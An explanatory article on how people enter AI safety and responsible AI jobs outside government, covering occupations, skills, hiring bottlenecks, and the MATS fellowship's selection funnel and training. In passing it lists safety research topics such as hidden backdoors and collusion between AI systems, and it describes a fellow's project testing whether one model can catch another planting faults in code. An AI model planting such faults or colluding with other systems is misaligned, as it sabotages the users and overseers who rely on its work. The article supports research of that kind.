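# Workforce pipelines for AI safety and responsible AI practitioners outside government

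## Who are these practitioners, and what is a workforce pipeline?

AI safety and responsible AI practitioners are people whose jobs include finding, studying or reducing the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some test models for the companies that build them. Others work in nonprofits and universities, where they study how automated decisions affect people or try to prevent disasters that more capable systems might cause. A workforce pipeline is the route people take into this work, from first interest through training and selection to a job, and then to staying in the field.

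### Four jobs and the terms behind them

Responsible AI is work to make AI systems fair, transparent, accountable and safe where people build and use them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in industry and takes 2018 as the year most technology companies began to engage with responsible AI.

A typical practitioner is an engineer who tests models for bias. Suppose a bank wants a model to screen loan applications. The engineer takes past loans with known outcomes, groups the borrowers by sex or ethnicity, and compares how often the model would have rejected people who repaid. If the rate is much higher for one group, the team has to change the model or shelve it. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job postings, interviewed 14 practitioners,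 and sorted the work into seven occupations, from engineer and data scientist to manager and policy analyst. Some posts involve more paperwork than coding. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. One ran safety tests before release and tracked the findings through tickets and quarterly reports, while another checked systems against the company's own policy and graded how serious each failure was.

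AI safety is research, policy and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The best-known job in the field is alignment researcher, someone who tries to ensure that an AI system does what people intend. An alignment researcher might test whether the reasoning a language model writes out is what produced its answer. She can add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes to match it, and then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

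Sociotechnical work considers an AI system together with the people, organisations and institutions around it. A social scientist at Data & Society, a New York nonprofit whose research covers the future of work, might interview warehouse staff about what they can do when the software that sets their shifts and targets is wrong. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes both fairness research on inequity and safety research on extinction as sociotechnical.

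A policy analyst in a nonprofit reads a draft law, works out what it would require of a developer, and writes a memo that a legislator's staff can use. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations look for when hiring, such jobs call for someone who can explain technical matters to non-experts and knows how political institutions work in practice.

All four people are practitioners, a term that covers anyone whose job includes responsible AI or AI safety work, whatever their title. The boundaries of both fields are loose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simplest definition of AI safety, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The bank engineer's work would count under this definition. They argue that the definition, though appealing, doesn't fit how safety researchers and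 organisations think and talk about their field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, also use "responsible AI" broadly, as an umbrella term for both communities. Anyone who counts the workforce also has to decide whether to include support staff, such as a payroll officer at a safety nonprofit, who may need no knowledge of AI.

"Outside government" covers companies, nonprofits, universities, foundations and independent auditors. The companies include both frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, and banks and retailers that only use AI. Rismani and Moon point out that often only large technology companies can afford their own responsible AI staff, and smaller firms hire consultants or auditors when they need them. Foundations employ few people, but their funding decisions determine what work many others can do. *Talent Constraints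 in AI Safety* puts the number of grantmakers working on AI safety at a few dozen worldwide. The term excludes staff of ministries, regulators and public research institutes, even when they do identical work.

### How the two communities formed

The responsible AI community owes much to academic research on automated decisions. By early 2018 a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning had been running for more than four years. Its success led to a full conference that February at New York University's law school, the first meeting of what is now ACM FAccT. The organisers expected more than 450 people and invited lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. One of the two prize-winning papers studied a risk-prediction tool that child-protection services used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The conference's philanthropic and industry funders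 included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook's research arm.

Nonprofits working on public-interest technology, meaning technical and policy work for the public's benefit, also contributed to this community. One example is Data & Society, whose founder, danah boyd, sat on its board from 2013. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* reported that by January 2015 the institute had two MacArthur grants totaling $1.2 million, as well as backing from Ford, Gates and Omidyar.

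The AI safety community began with worry about catastrophe. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, dates its founding to 2000, when it was called the Singularity Institute and aimed to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. Between 2006 and 2012, he wrote the essays that led to LessWrong, an online forum that became one of the community's main meeting places. From 2013, the institute ran workshops for researchers from other backgrounds and paid for local groups to hold their own. Work that enlarges or strengthens a field is called field-building, and the institute was doing it well before there were many jobs to fill.

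Effective altruism, a movement that asks how people can do the most good with their money and careers, strongly influenced how the AI safety community developed. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four activities that hold the community together: forecasting, research, prize competitions, and online community-building, which includes career advice. This last activity helps to explain why AI safety has such a deliberate pipeline, because a movement that already gave career advice could direct people towards a new field. Much of this happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

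### Which harms matter most

Academics usually refer to the research side of the responsible AI community as AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from its two main conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Ethics researchers wrote about racial disparity, facial recognition, software that manages workers, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. Safety researchers wrote about catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors in models, self-improving agents, and collusion between AI systems. The ethics papers dealt mostly with existing harms, and the safety papers with harms that more capable AI might cause.

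*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) names a complaint that each side has about the other. The "distraction argument" is that a focus on unlikely but extreme risks draws talent, money and attention away from harms that marginalised groups already face. The "scoping argument" is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too general for an engineer to act on.

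The strength of the distraction argument depends on whether the two fields draw on the same money and people. A donor who gives only because of extinction risk might never have paid for a fairness audit, so that money may not have been taken from responsible AI. But a computer science graduate who takes a job in one field is unavailable to the other, at least for a while. The scoping argument is weaker than it looks, since plenty of responsible AI work is as concrete as the bank engineer's test. Nobody can code a remedy like giving workers a say over their scheduling software into the model, but that only means someone other than the engineer has to act.

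The two fields still overlap considerably. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both are working on explaining what a model does and on addressing poor benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models) and weak governance. An auditor who can show that test questions leaked into a model's training data is useful to both fields.

Yet the two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller traced co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one community. Individuals were less clearly divided, as about half of the researchers with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify the papers in their study, checked 272 of its decisions themselves, and put 95.4% of the papers in a category for work that hardly engages with the other field.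 This is mostly indifference, since only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright. The two communities have different priorities and funders, and a newcomer who enters through one community's programmes may learn little about the jobs in the other.

### From first contact to senior post

The route has roughly five stages. People may first encounter the field through a video, a book, a lecture or a friend. They then learn the basic ideas in a course, which is often short and online. Next, they work on a real project under a mentor, often through a fellowship (a funded, fixed-term place usually won in open competition). After that they take a first job, and some years later they move into a senior post, where they set the direction of the work and supervise others.

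People in AI safety describe this sequence explicitly. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* sketched the usual order for a student: take an introductory course, apply to the competitive paid fellowships just in case, do an unpaid project that is easier to get into, then reapply to the fellowships. Roman's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* covers similar stages and looks for the points where people fail to progress. People watch a video about AI risk and never learn where to go next. Applicants rejected by a fellowship lose heart and stop applying. Some who are accepted move from one fellowship to another without reaching a permanent job. Roman acknowledges that the evidence for some of these problems amounts to speculation by people who have run or finished programmes.

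Many people go through the stages out of order. One of Roman's readers, a mid-career generalist at a grantmaking organisation outside the field, became serious about AI safety after seeing an advertisement for grantmaking jobs on LinkedIn, and took a first course only after applying and being rejected. Frontier AI companies skip the early stages for some posts. Hiring managers and research leads told MATS Research, which runs a training programme for safety researchers, that these companies draw heavily on their existing engineers to build safety measures into products. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI practitioners in industry often still lacked the expertise and training to do the work well, which suggests that many took on the duty first and learned as they went.

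### Why more applicants need not mean more workers

A pipeline is a flow: so many people apply, train or start work in a given year. The workforce is a stock, the number of people in post on a given day. The two are connected by simple arithmetic:

workers at the end of the year = workers at the start + people who join − people who leave

That sum excludes applicants and trainees until someone hires them. For example, a hypothetical field might have 200 workers and one training programme, from which employers hire all their new staff.

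| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Training places | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| New hires | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Departures | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Workers at year's end | 205 | 210 | 215 |

In the second year applicants double. The programme still has 40 places, so it turns away 760 people instead of 360, and employers still hire 20. In the third year a foundation pays for 40 more places. Twice as many people finish the training, but employers still have only 20 posts, so 60 trainees go without a job in the field, up from 20. The workforce grows by five people each year, as it would have if interest had stayed flat. Adding up the programme's graduates over the years would not give the size of the workforce either, because some leave the field and, where there are several programmes, some complete more than one.

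Something like this seems to be happening in AI safety. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the shortage was of senior people. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations with money to spend still hire very selectively and prefer people who need little guidance. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and its interviewees described positions that stayed open for months despite hundreds of applicants. The sample was small, with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. Most of the 18 had come forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so the sample probably over-represents people who have struggled to find work in the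 field, but the hiring side described the same crowding.

If supervision limits hiring, the remedy is to add supervisors at the far end of the pipeline. One research manager who moved into the invented field with time to supervise five juniors could raise the next year's hires from 20 to 26, including herself, without any more people applying for training, provided there was money for the salaries.

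## What skills do the jobs require?

Employers in both AI safety and responsible AI look for technical knowledge, and most also want people who can explain their findings to colleagues from other fields. A responsible AI practitioner may find a fault in a model and then struggle to get anyone to fix it, whereas AI safety employers say they have trouble finding people who can choose a worthwhile research problem and work on it without much help.

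### Seven occupations in responsible AI

Rismani and Moon produced the first detailed map of responsible AI jobs, using 79 job postings and interviews with 14 practitioners. They searched three job sites every two months from March 2020 to March 2022 for terms such as "AI ethics lead", and took more postings from specialist mailing lists. They found 94 postings and kept the 79 that came from companies or nonprofits and involved putting AI ethics into practice. They added the interviews because a posting shows only what a recruiter hopes to find.

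| Occupation | Postings | Interviews | What employers usually asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | 2 | PhD in computer science or a related field |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | 3 | PhD, in just over half of postings |
| Data scientist | 10 | 0 | Bachelor's degree in a quantitative field, or higher |
| Engineer | 8 | 0 | Experience of software and machine learning |
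| Manager | 7 | 5 | Bachelor's degree, mostly technical, and industry experience |
| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 | Knowledge of law and policy, no set degree |
| Director | 4 | 2 | Experience of leading teams |

Technical researchers develop ways to make models fairer, safer, more private or easier to explain. Their employers expect the research to serve the company's needs, so the job includes reporting to product, legal and executive teams. It requires programming, usually in Python, and a grounding in machine learning and statistics. The attitudes employers mentioned most were curiosity and an interest in working across disciplines. One research manager cared more about experience leading research than about a computer science PhD.

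Data scientists in any company collect and clean data, then build and test models. In responsible AI jobs, they also test models for fairness and transparency, and read regulations and standards to see what else to test. Employers therefore asked for some knowledge of sociology and AI regulation alongside programming and statistics. A few wanted people who cared deeply about the data that goes into a model.

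Engineers build the tools that make such tests routine, such as code that every team in the company can run on a new model before release. This takes experience of software development and large language models, plus some knowledge of system safety, the discipline of preventing accidents in complex systems. Few employers mentioned communication skills for engineers, but employers said more about attitude for engineers than for any other occupation. They wanted people who get results, take on tasks nobody assigned them and care how their work affects society.

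Researchers in law, philosophy and the social sciences assess how a system affects people, and they pass ideas between product, policy and legal teams. They need to know current law, how companies build AI, and how to run interview and statistical studies. Employers also wanted basic programming skills. Interviewees said these researchers were very difficult to recruit and that the job suited resourceful, creative problem solvers.

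Policy analysts work out what a law or company policy requires, help put it into effect, and give regulators feedback. Employers asked for integrity and sound judgement as well as legal knowledge. The one analyst in the study, a lawyer, said the job took courage because it meant repeatedly questioning the status quo over a long time.

Managers either bring responsible AI into product development or start a company-wide programme. They need business sense and the ability to balance competing priorities and, above all, to listen and persuade. Directors set the strategy, advise executives and build the company's expertise, and they need to earn the trust of staff at every level. A director at a start-up may have little time for these tasks.

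Employers often hired people whose backgrounds differed from those they advertised for. Most adverts for managers that named a degree specified a technical one, yet most of the five managers had studied subjects like philosophy, media studies or policy and had taught themselves about AI ethics. Across all the occupations, employers listed skills from many disciplines, while the people in post had usually specialised in one or two and learned to work with the rest. An applicant with half the listed skills may therefore have a better chance than the advert suggests.

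Rismani and Moon's account has gaps. They interviewed no data scientists or engineers, so what they say about those jobs rests on 18 job postings. All their data were in English, from North America and Europe, and the most recent postings predate ChatGPT. Only one posting was for a safety specialist who would test language models for failures.

Employers have since split the work into more specialised jobs. In *From Principles to Frameworks to Professionalization*, Donig (2025) lists newer titles such as algorithmic bias analyst, AI safety engineer and model governance specialist. She is a research fellow at All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that runs a mentoring programme for people who want to enter the field. She thinks everyone, including staff in non-technical posts, now needs to understand how AI systems work, and that knowledge of regulation has gone from useful to essential. Her article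 is commentary and is not based on a count of job adverts. She also warns that fixed requirements could shut out people from unusual backgrounds. Such requirements would have excluded several of the managers whom Rismani and Moon interviewed.

### More professional, but short of training and time

Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published up to August 2025, giving a broader picture of how the work has changed. They started with 45 studies they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The 161 studies they kept include Rismani and Moon's, so the review is not an independent check on that study's map.

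Deng and colleagues found that the work had become more professional. In the early studies, many practitioners had never done any fairness testing. Those who had were often reacting to a public scandal or acting on their own initiative, and some came across bias by chance. After 2023, more practitioners described in-house procedures, and teams had begun to look for bias while still deciding what a model should do. User experience researchers, who study how people use a product, helped by collecting examples of harm. Documentation had earlier depended on whoever cared enough to write things down, but some practitioners now have it among their performance targets.

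Some of this trend may come from changes in who takes part in studies. A company with a fairness team has specialists for researchers to interview, and they will naturally describe more testing than ordinary developers did in 2019. A study by Vaast that the review covers provides better evidence, because Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously, though this doesn't show that those people had the skills to practice it.

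More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people responsible for this work often lack the expertise or training for it. Many practitioners who use fairness software don't understand how its measures differ. One measure, disparate impact, compares the share of each group that a model selects. Another, equal opportunity, compares those shares only among people who deserve to be selected, as the bank engineer did with borrowers who had repaid. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran all the measures their software offered without understanding them, then used the results to argue that the model was fair.

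Practitioners also struggle to share knowledge with colleagues in other roles. Engineers have trouble explaining an audit to managers, and lawyers and designers have trouble turning a policy into something an engineer can build. Generative AI has made both problems worse. A tester can count how many applications a loan model rejects, but a chatbot can write almost anything, and practitioners find it hard to say what a fair answer would be or which groups it might affect.

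Training alone wouldn't be enough, because a data scientist who knows exactly which test to run still can't run it properly in two days. Over 120 papers also mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe understaffed teams and deadlines that product teams set without them, and many papers connect these conditions to burnout. The problems are worst at start-ups. However, the number of papers doesn't show what share of practitioners have these problems. Most of the evidence is also self-reported, since 106 of the studies used interviews, while only three observed people at work through contextual inquiry and two ran controlled experiments.

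The evidence comes mostly from the West, and only nine papers included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues give the United States' share of papers as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but it is the largest source on either count. The Western skew matters because the knowledge a job requires depends on local law. European practitioners often learned about privacy through the EU's data protection rules, and Australians cited their government's ethics principles. This literature doesn't show what an employer in Lagos or Jakarta needs.

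Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, question whether missing skills are the main problem. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for detecting human trafficking and supporting its victims. People in this field want to stop exploitation but disagree about what a responsible system would do. An investigator may put detection and evidence first, while someone who supports survivors may worry more about safety. Some developers treat certain features of escort adverts as signs of trafficking, although the same features occur in adverts for consensual sex work. Choosing these signals is more than a technical decision because it determines whom the police will watch. With better statistics, a developer could estimate how often a signal is wrong, but she would still have to judge how many mistaken investigations are acceptable, and people from different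 professions will judge that differently. The sample is small and the field unusual, but the finding is a good reason to hire people from different professional backgrounds.

### Responsibility without authority

Many practitioners are responsible for ethics in companies where other people make the decisions. In *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf (2020) used interviews and observation to study these "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, whose job titles vary. Moss told Marketplace, in *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics*, that part of the work is to imagine the worst possible use of a product and how it might affect people, including those who never use it. According to Data & Society's *Too Big a Word*, ethics owners often work between the legal and product teams, and they sit on or coordinate review boards. *Owning Ethics* describes one who turned the Universal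 Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out problematic business customers.

Product designers and engineers don't always think ethics is part of their job, and some consider the ethics owner a nuisance. Results are hard to prove, because an ethics owner can't point to a harm that didn't happen the way a sales team can point to revenue. Companies also hold data mainly on their users, so a firm that sells doorbell cameras knows very little about the neighbours its customers film. Moss and Metcalf add that a solution for one product may not suit another, while the industry prefers solutions it can reuse everywhere. They found it easier for ethics owners to win changes that limit harm than changes that actively benefit users. An ethics owner may also personally disagree with the company whose profits she is supposed to protect.

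Few ethics owners have the authority to give orders. Ali, whose interviews with ethics staff feature in Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support*, found that they had to build relationships with product teams carefully to get anything done, and that some products launched without their input. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) calls such people "ethics entrepreneurs" and describes the risks of the work as falling on individuals. This lack of authority helps explain why employers ask for communication skills in so many of these jobs. Some of Rismani and Moon's interviewees had to keep explaining why their company should pay for ethics assessments at all. A practitioner with a formal right to delay a release would depend less on persuasion.

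### Does one person have to know everything?

Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can't Sit With Us*, criticise the idea of the "ethical unicorn", a programmer with a little social awareness who can supposedly solve any ethical problem alone. Their main target is university teaching. After analysing more than 100 syllabuses for AI ethics courses, they argue that computer science departments reduce ethics to what fits their own methods and leave students believing they have mastered it. A module can't replace the years social scientists spend learning to study how people live and work.

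Raji and colleagues also point out that engineers are often absent when a company makes the decision that leads to harm. Sales staff or executives may decide where to sell a system without telling its builders. Their example is the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed in 1907. A Royal Commission blamed the engineer Theodore Cooper, but a later review of the organisation found that confusing contracts had left responsibility unclear, a problem that more ethics training for Cooper would not have fixed.

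Many employers also expect too many skills from one person. Some adverts for social science researchers, for example, combined law, programming, qualitative research and project management. Yet Rismani and Moon found that the people who did these jobs well were not "unicorns" with every skill, and many of the managers they interviewed preferred to build teams from several disciplines. A small company that can afford only one practitioner has more reason to want breadth, but that person mainly needs to know enough about each field to recognise when to call in a specialist.

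### What AI safety employers look for

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which drew on 31 interviews in 2024, divides researchers and research staff into three types. Connectors come up with new lines of research. Iterators develop an existing line through repeated experiments, learning from each result. Amplifiers manage people and projects to help a team get more done. The largest AI companies wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, but asked for less experience. Those with ten to thirty staff also gave priority to Amplifiers, presumably because a founder can no longer supervise everyone.

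In John Teichman's interviews for MATS in late 2025, employers still wanted iterators, but they described research taste as the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Research taste means being able to spot a promising direction, cut it down to a manageable project and decide what to do first. For example, when an experiment has produced no clear result after three weeks, a researcher with good taste can decide, without always asking a supervisor, whether to change the method, wait for more data or drop the idea. Employers also wanted people who can find their way around a large existing codebase and know when a quick script will do.

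BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar findings. Hiring managers told BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, that they wanted people who could lead a piece of work independently. Such people had a strong track record, either from years of professional experience or from a few impressive projects, so a recent graduate can qualify in principle.

Independence is hard to judge from a CV. According to MATS, employers most trust their own experience of working with a candidate or a recommendation from a colleague they know well, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Some complained that a three-month fellowship project is often too short for them to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times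 as many people.

It makes sense for employers to rely on people they know when a mistake would be serious, but this puts outsiders at a disadvantage. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. Many of them must have worked independently for years, but they lacked someone in the field who could vouch for that.

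MATS distinguishes research from implementation at frontier AI companies. A researcher might find a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests. An implementation engineer then has to build it into a product without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. People can't learn implementation work outside such a company, and it usually requires years of software engineering experience.

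### How AI changes the demand for junior staff

AI agents now do much of the coding that junior staff used to do. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers get more out of these tools because they notice badly designed code and can tell the agent what to change. Junior engineers more often accept the agent's code, which someone else has to rewrite later. The organisations expected that they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more everyday experiments.

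The same tools could help some newcomers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, discusses how coding agents have begun to reduce the engineering skill that AI research requires. A biologist or economist with a good idea may no longer need years of programming practice to test it, but would still need to recognise a bad experiment, even when an agent has written it up convincingly.

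These are employers' forecasts, and MATS had not formally checked how its 2024 predictions turned out, though Teichman's impression was that they had been roughly right. If the new ones are also right, the field has a problem, because today's senior researchers learned their judgement by doing junior work. An organisation that stops hiring juniors saves supervision time now, but if they all stop, nobody will be training future supervisors.

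### Scarce managers and operations staff

Senior researchers are scarce partly because the field is young. It has grown quickly by attracting students and recent graduates, so few people have ten years' experience. Research managers can make up for some of this shortage. At MATS Research, they guide, coordinate and support the researchers in its training programme. A good manager doesn't need to be an outstanding researcher, so a competent researcher who moves into management may achieve more through other people's projects than through her own. Many prefer to stay in research, which tends to get the field's recognition.

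Operations staff run an organisation's contracts, finances, recruitment and events. An accountant can come from almost any sector, but someone who runs a fellowship or manages researchers usually needs to know the field. Employers say that applicants for these roles tend to have either that knowledge or senior experience, but seldom both. Most training programmes select for research ability, so generalists have fewer ways into the field. A shortage of operations staff can delay other hiring, because an organisation with money for five more researchers may be unable to take them on until somebody can run its payroll, office and recruitment.

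Foundations report a similar shortage of grantmakers. The evidence on all these jobs is mostly anecdotal, and much of it comes from MATS, which has a clear interest in the subject because it trains people for the field and raises money to do so. However, MATS also found that many juniors struggle to get hired, which does not make its own training look good.

### Governance jobs and the thin evidence about them

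AI governance covers the laws, standards and company rules that control how developers build and use AI. Teichman's interviewees said that many candidates with strong technical skills don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist, what they can regulate, and how the US Congress differs from the executive branch. Much of this is hard to learn from books. Analysts have to know when a proposal could succeed and whose support it needs, and get along with people who disagree with them. Employers said that good analysts sometimes fail because they can't accept a partial win. MATS recommends placing trainees in congressional offices, think tanks or agencies, where they can watch policy being made.

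Some jobs also require specialist knowledge of, for example, computer chips, information security or China's AI industry. Much of the work is in Washington or Brussels, which narrows the choice further.

These claims are plausible, but little systematic evidence supports them, and a student choosing between a law degree and a technical one would find very little data to help her. MATS spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research and warns that its conclusions about governance are weaker. The most thorough public account of governance hiring dates from 2023, before much of the current regulation existed. The evidence on responsible AI is no better, as Rismani and Moon had only four job adverts and one interview for policy analysts.

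### Why so few researchers study people

Relatively few researchers in AI safety and ethics collect data from people, although both fields are concerned with harm to people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) investigated why by surveying 93 researchers in the two fields and interviewing 17 of them about human research methods, including interviews, surveys, experiments and fieldwork. In every discipline they compared, researchers valued these methods more than they used them.

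Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, with an average score of 2.6 on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of funding averaged 2.3 and difficulty finding participants 1.8. One interviewee had planned a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI, but it did not go ahead because a grant fell through. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Human studies also need ethics approval, and many companies and nonprofits have no committee to give it.

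Skills and attitudes also affect whether researchers use human methods. Technical researchers scored uncertainty about methods at 1.9, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers. They also saw less advantage in human methods over alternatives such as automated tests. Some of their doubts are reasonable. Interviewees from several disciplines said existing experiments were badly controlled, and a company may replace a model before a long study of it is finished. Other obstacles have more to do with status. One doctoral student was quietly working their own interests into a thesis because the supervisor cared only about improving test scores. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as women's work.

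Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference and their own contacts, and about 70% of those surveyed were academics. The researchers all do research with human participants, and the people who agreed to an interview probably liked it too. If sceptics stayed away, resistance to such research is greater than the survey suggests. An employer who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier will need someone who can recruit participants, ask non-leading questions and follow people for months, skills that few technical jobs teach.

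### A bias complaint about a hiring tool

A hypothetical case shows how the seven occupations fit together. A company sells software that reads CVs and forwards the best ones to a recruiter. An accountant applies for a job through it after two years at home with a child. The software rejects her within minutes, and she complains that it discriminates against women.

The manager takes up the complaint and persuades the product team to hand over its data and delay the next release. This takes tact because the delay will make the team miss a deadline. The policy analyst works out which discrimination laws apply, whether the company may use information about applicants' sex to test the tool, and what the company must tell its clients.

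The data scientist then looks at 1,000 past applicants. The tool forwarded 240 of 600 men (40%) and 112 of 400 women (28%). That is a disparate impact ratio of 28 ÷ 40, or 0.7, where 1 would mean equal rates. The product team replies that the men may have been better qualified. To check, the data scientist needs a way to determine who was qualified without relying on the software.

The social science researcher asks experienced recruiters to reread all 1,000 CVs without seeing the tool's decisions, and they judge 300 men and 200 women to be qualified. She also interviews rejected applicants, several of whom mention time away from work. The data scientist then divides the qualified applicants by whether they had taken time away from work.

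| Qualified applicants | Women forwarded | Men forwarded |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 64 of 80 (80%) | 192 of 240 (80%) |
| Career break | 36 of 120 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |

Among qualified people, the tool forwarded 70% of men and 50% of women, so it fails the equal opportunity test by 20 percentage points. The table also shows that the tool treats men and women with the same work history alike but marks down career breaks, which more of the women have had. The tool had no data on anyone's sex, so deleting that information would change nothing. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried that remedy on other models.

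The technical researcher tries to stop the model from penalising career breaks. Removing the dates of each job may not be enough, because the model could still infer a break from a graduation year and a short list of jobs. If she succeeds, and the tool forwards 80% of all qualified applicants, 60 more women and 30 more men will reach a recruiter. The engineer turns the data scientist's analysis into an automatic test that every new version must pass. The social science researcher points out that the recruiters may share some of the tool's biases, so she has them judge a sample of the CVs again with the career breaks hidden to see whether their judgements change.

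The director must decide whether to ask the company's executives to suspend the tool while this goes on. Clients will complain and the sales team will object, but the executives may agree if she has earned their trust. If she hasn't, the company may keep selling the tool even if her colleagues prove that it passes over qualified women.

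## How do AI safety fellowships select and train people?

AI safety fellowships pair each fellow with experienced researchers and usually pay the fellow to spend two to five months on a project. MATS, one of the most prestigious, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort, its largest until then. Most of its fellows work in Berkeley, California, and others in London. MATS began running three cohorts a year that autumn.

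MATS applicants choose from seven broad research areas, called tracks. The most popular is empirical research, which means running experiments on AI models. The others are theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. MATS introduced the last two in autumn 2026. The founding and field-building track is open to generalists who want to start new projects.

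### From application form to offer

Suppose a software engineer with a physics PhD applied to MATS for summer 2026. She would have chosen the empirical track and described her background and motivation on a first application form, which MATS estimates takes one or two hours. She would not have needed experience in AI safety. MATS bars applicants from using a language model to write their answers, but it used one to screen and score them.

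In earlier MATS cohorts, mentors did most of the reviewing, each for their own stream (a group of related projects under one or more mentors). In summer 2026, MATS began by reviewing all applicants centrally. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

| Step | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
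| Went on to apply to mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Had a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The biggest cut came after the first screen, when the language model scored applicants against set criteria. On the empirical track the formula was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

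MATS weighted technical execution as 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. It also multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one.

Suppose the engineer scores 8 out of 10 for research skills, 6 for machine learning, 9 for software, 5 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. Her technical mark is 6.7. If her physics research counts as adjacent, her research mark falls from 8 to 6.8, and her total is also 6.8. Her total would be 7.4 if her research were a direct match and 5.8 if it were a distant one. That 1.6-point difference is larger than the 0.9 points she would lose by scoring zero for software engineering. Mentors have only a few hours for each fellow, so there is good reason to prefer people who know the subject.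 But MATS also says it wants talent that traditional routes overlook, and this formula makes such people harder to find.

The engineer did well enough to apply to individual streams, and could apply to as many as she liked. Some mentors set their own tests or held interviews. Each stream could also choose whether to use a test of research taste. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 394 of about 600 empirical applicants at this stage took that test.

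MATS (2026) found that mentors who study the inner workings of models gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while those who design safeguards against untrustworthy models preferred software engineering and soft skills. Each stream then ranked the people it wanted. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

### Three months on one project

The engineer joins the "megastream", a group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations who recruit through one shared application. At the start, Anthropic runs a session where dozens of researchers pitch projects. She has about a week to try out the ideas she likes before submitting her preferences. One idea is to test whether an AI model can catch another model planting faults in code. She runs a small version, finds that the planted faults are neither too obvious nor impossible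 to spot, and ranks the project first. From the second week, the researcher who pitched it is her main mentor.

Other streams choose projects differently. A group building cybersecurity tests sets the project's direction and lets the fellow decide how to carry it out. In a theoretical stream, the mentor and fellow discuss possible topics and aim to settle on one by the second week.

The engineer works 40 hours a week and meets her mentor for at least one hour a week, with written messages in between. Over 12 weeks, she could work 480 hours and get as little as 12 hours of her mentor's time. A research manager also meets her most weeks to track progress and help with problems such as a delayed experiment or a grant deadline. Some mentors give much more time, and two or three hours a week is not unusual at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that studies how neural networks work.

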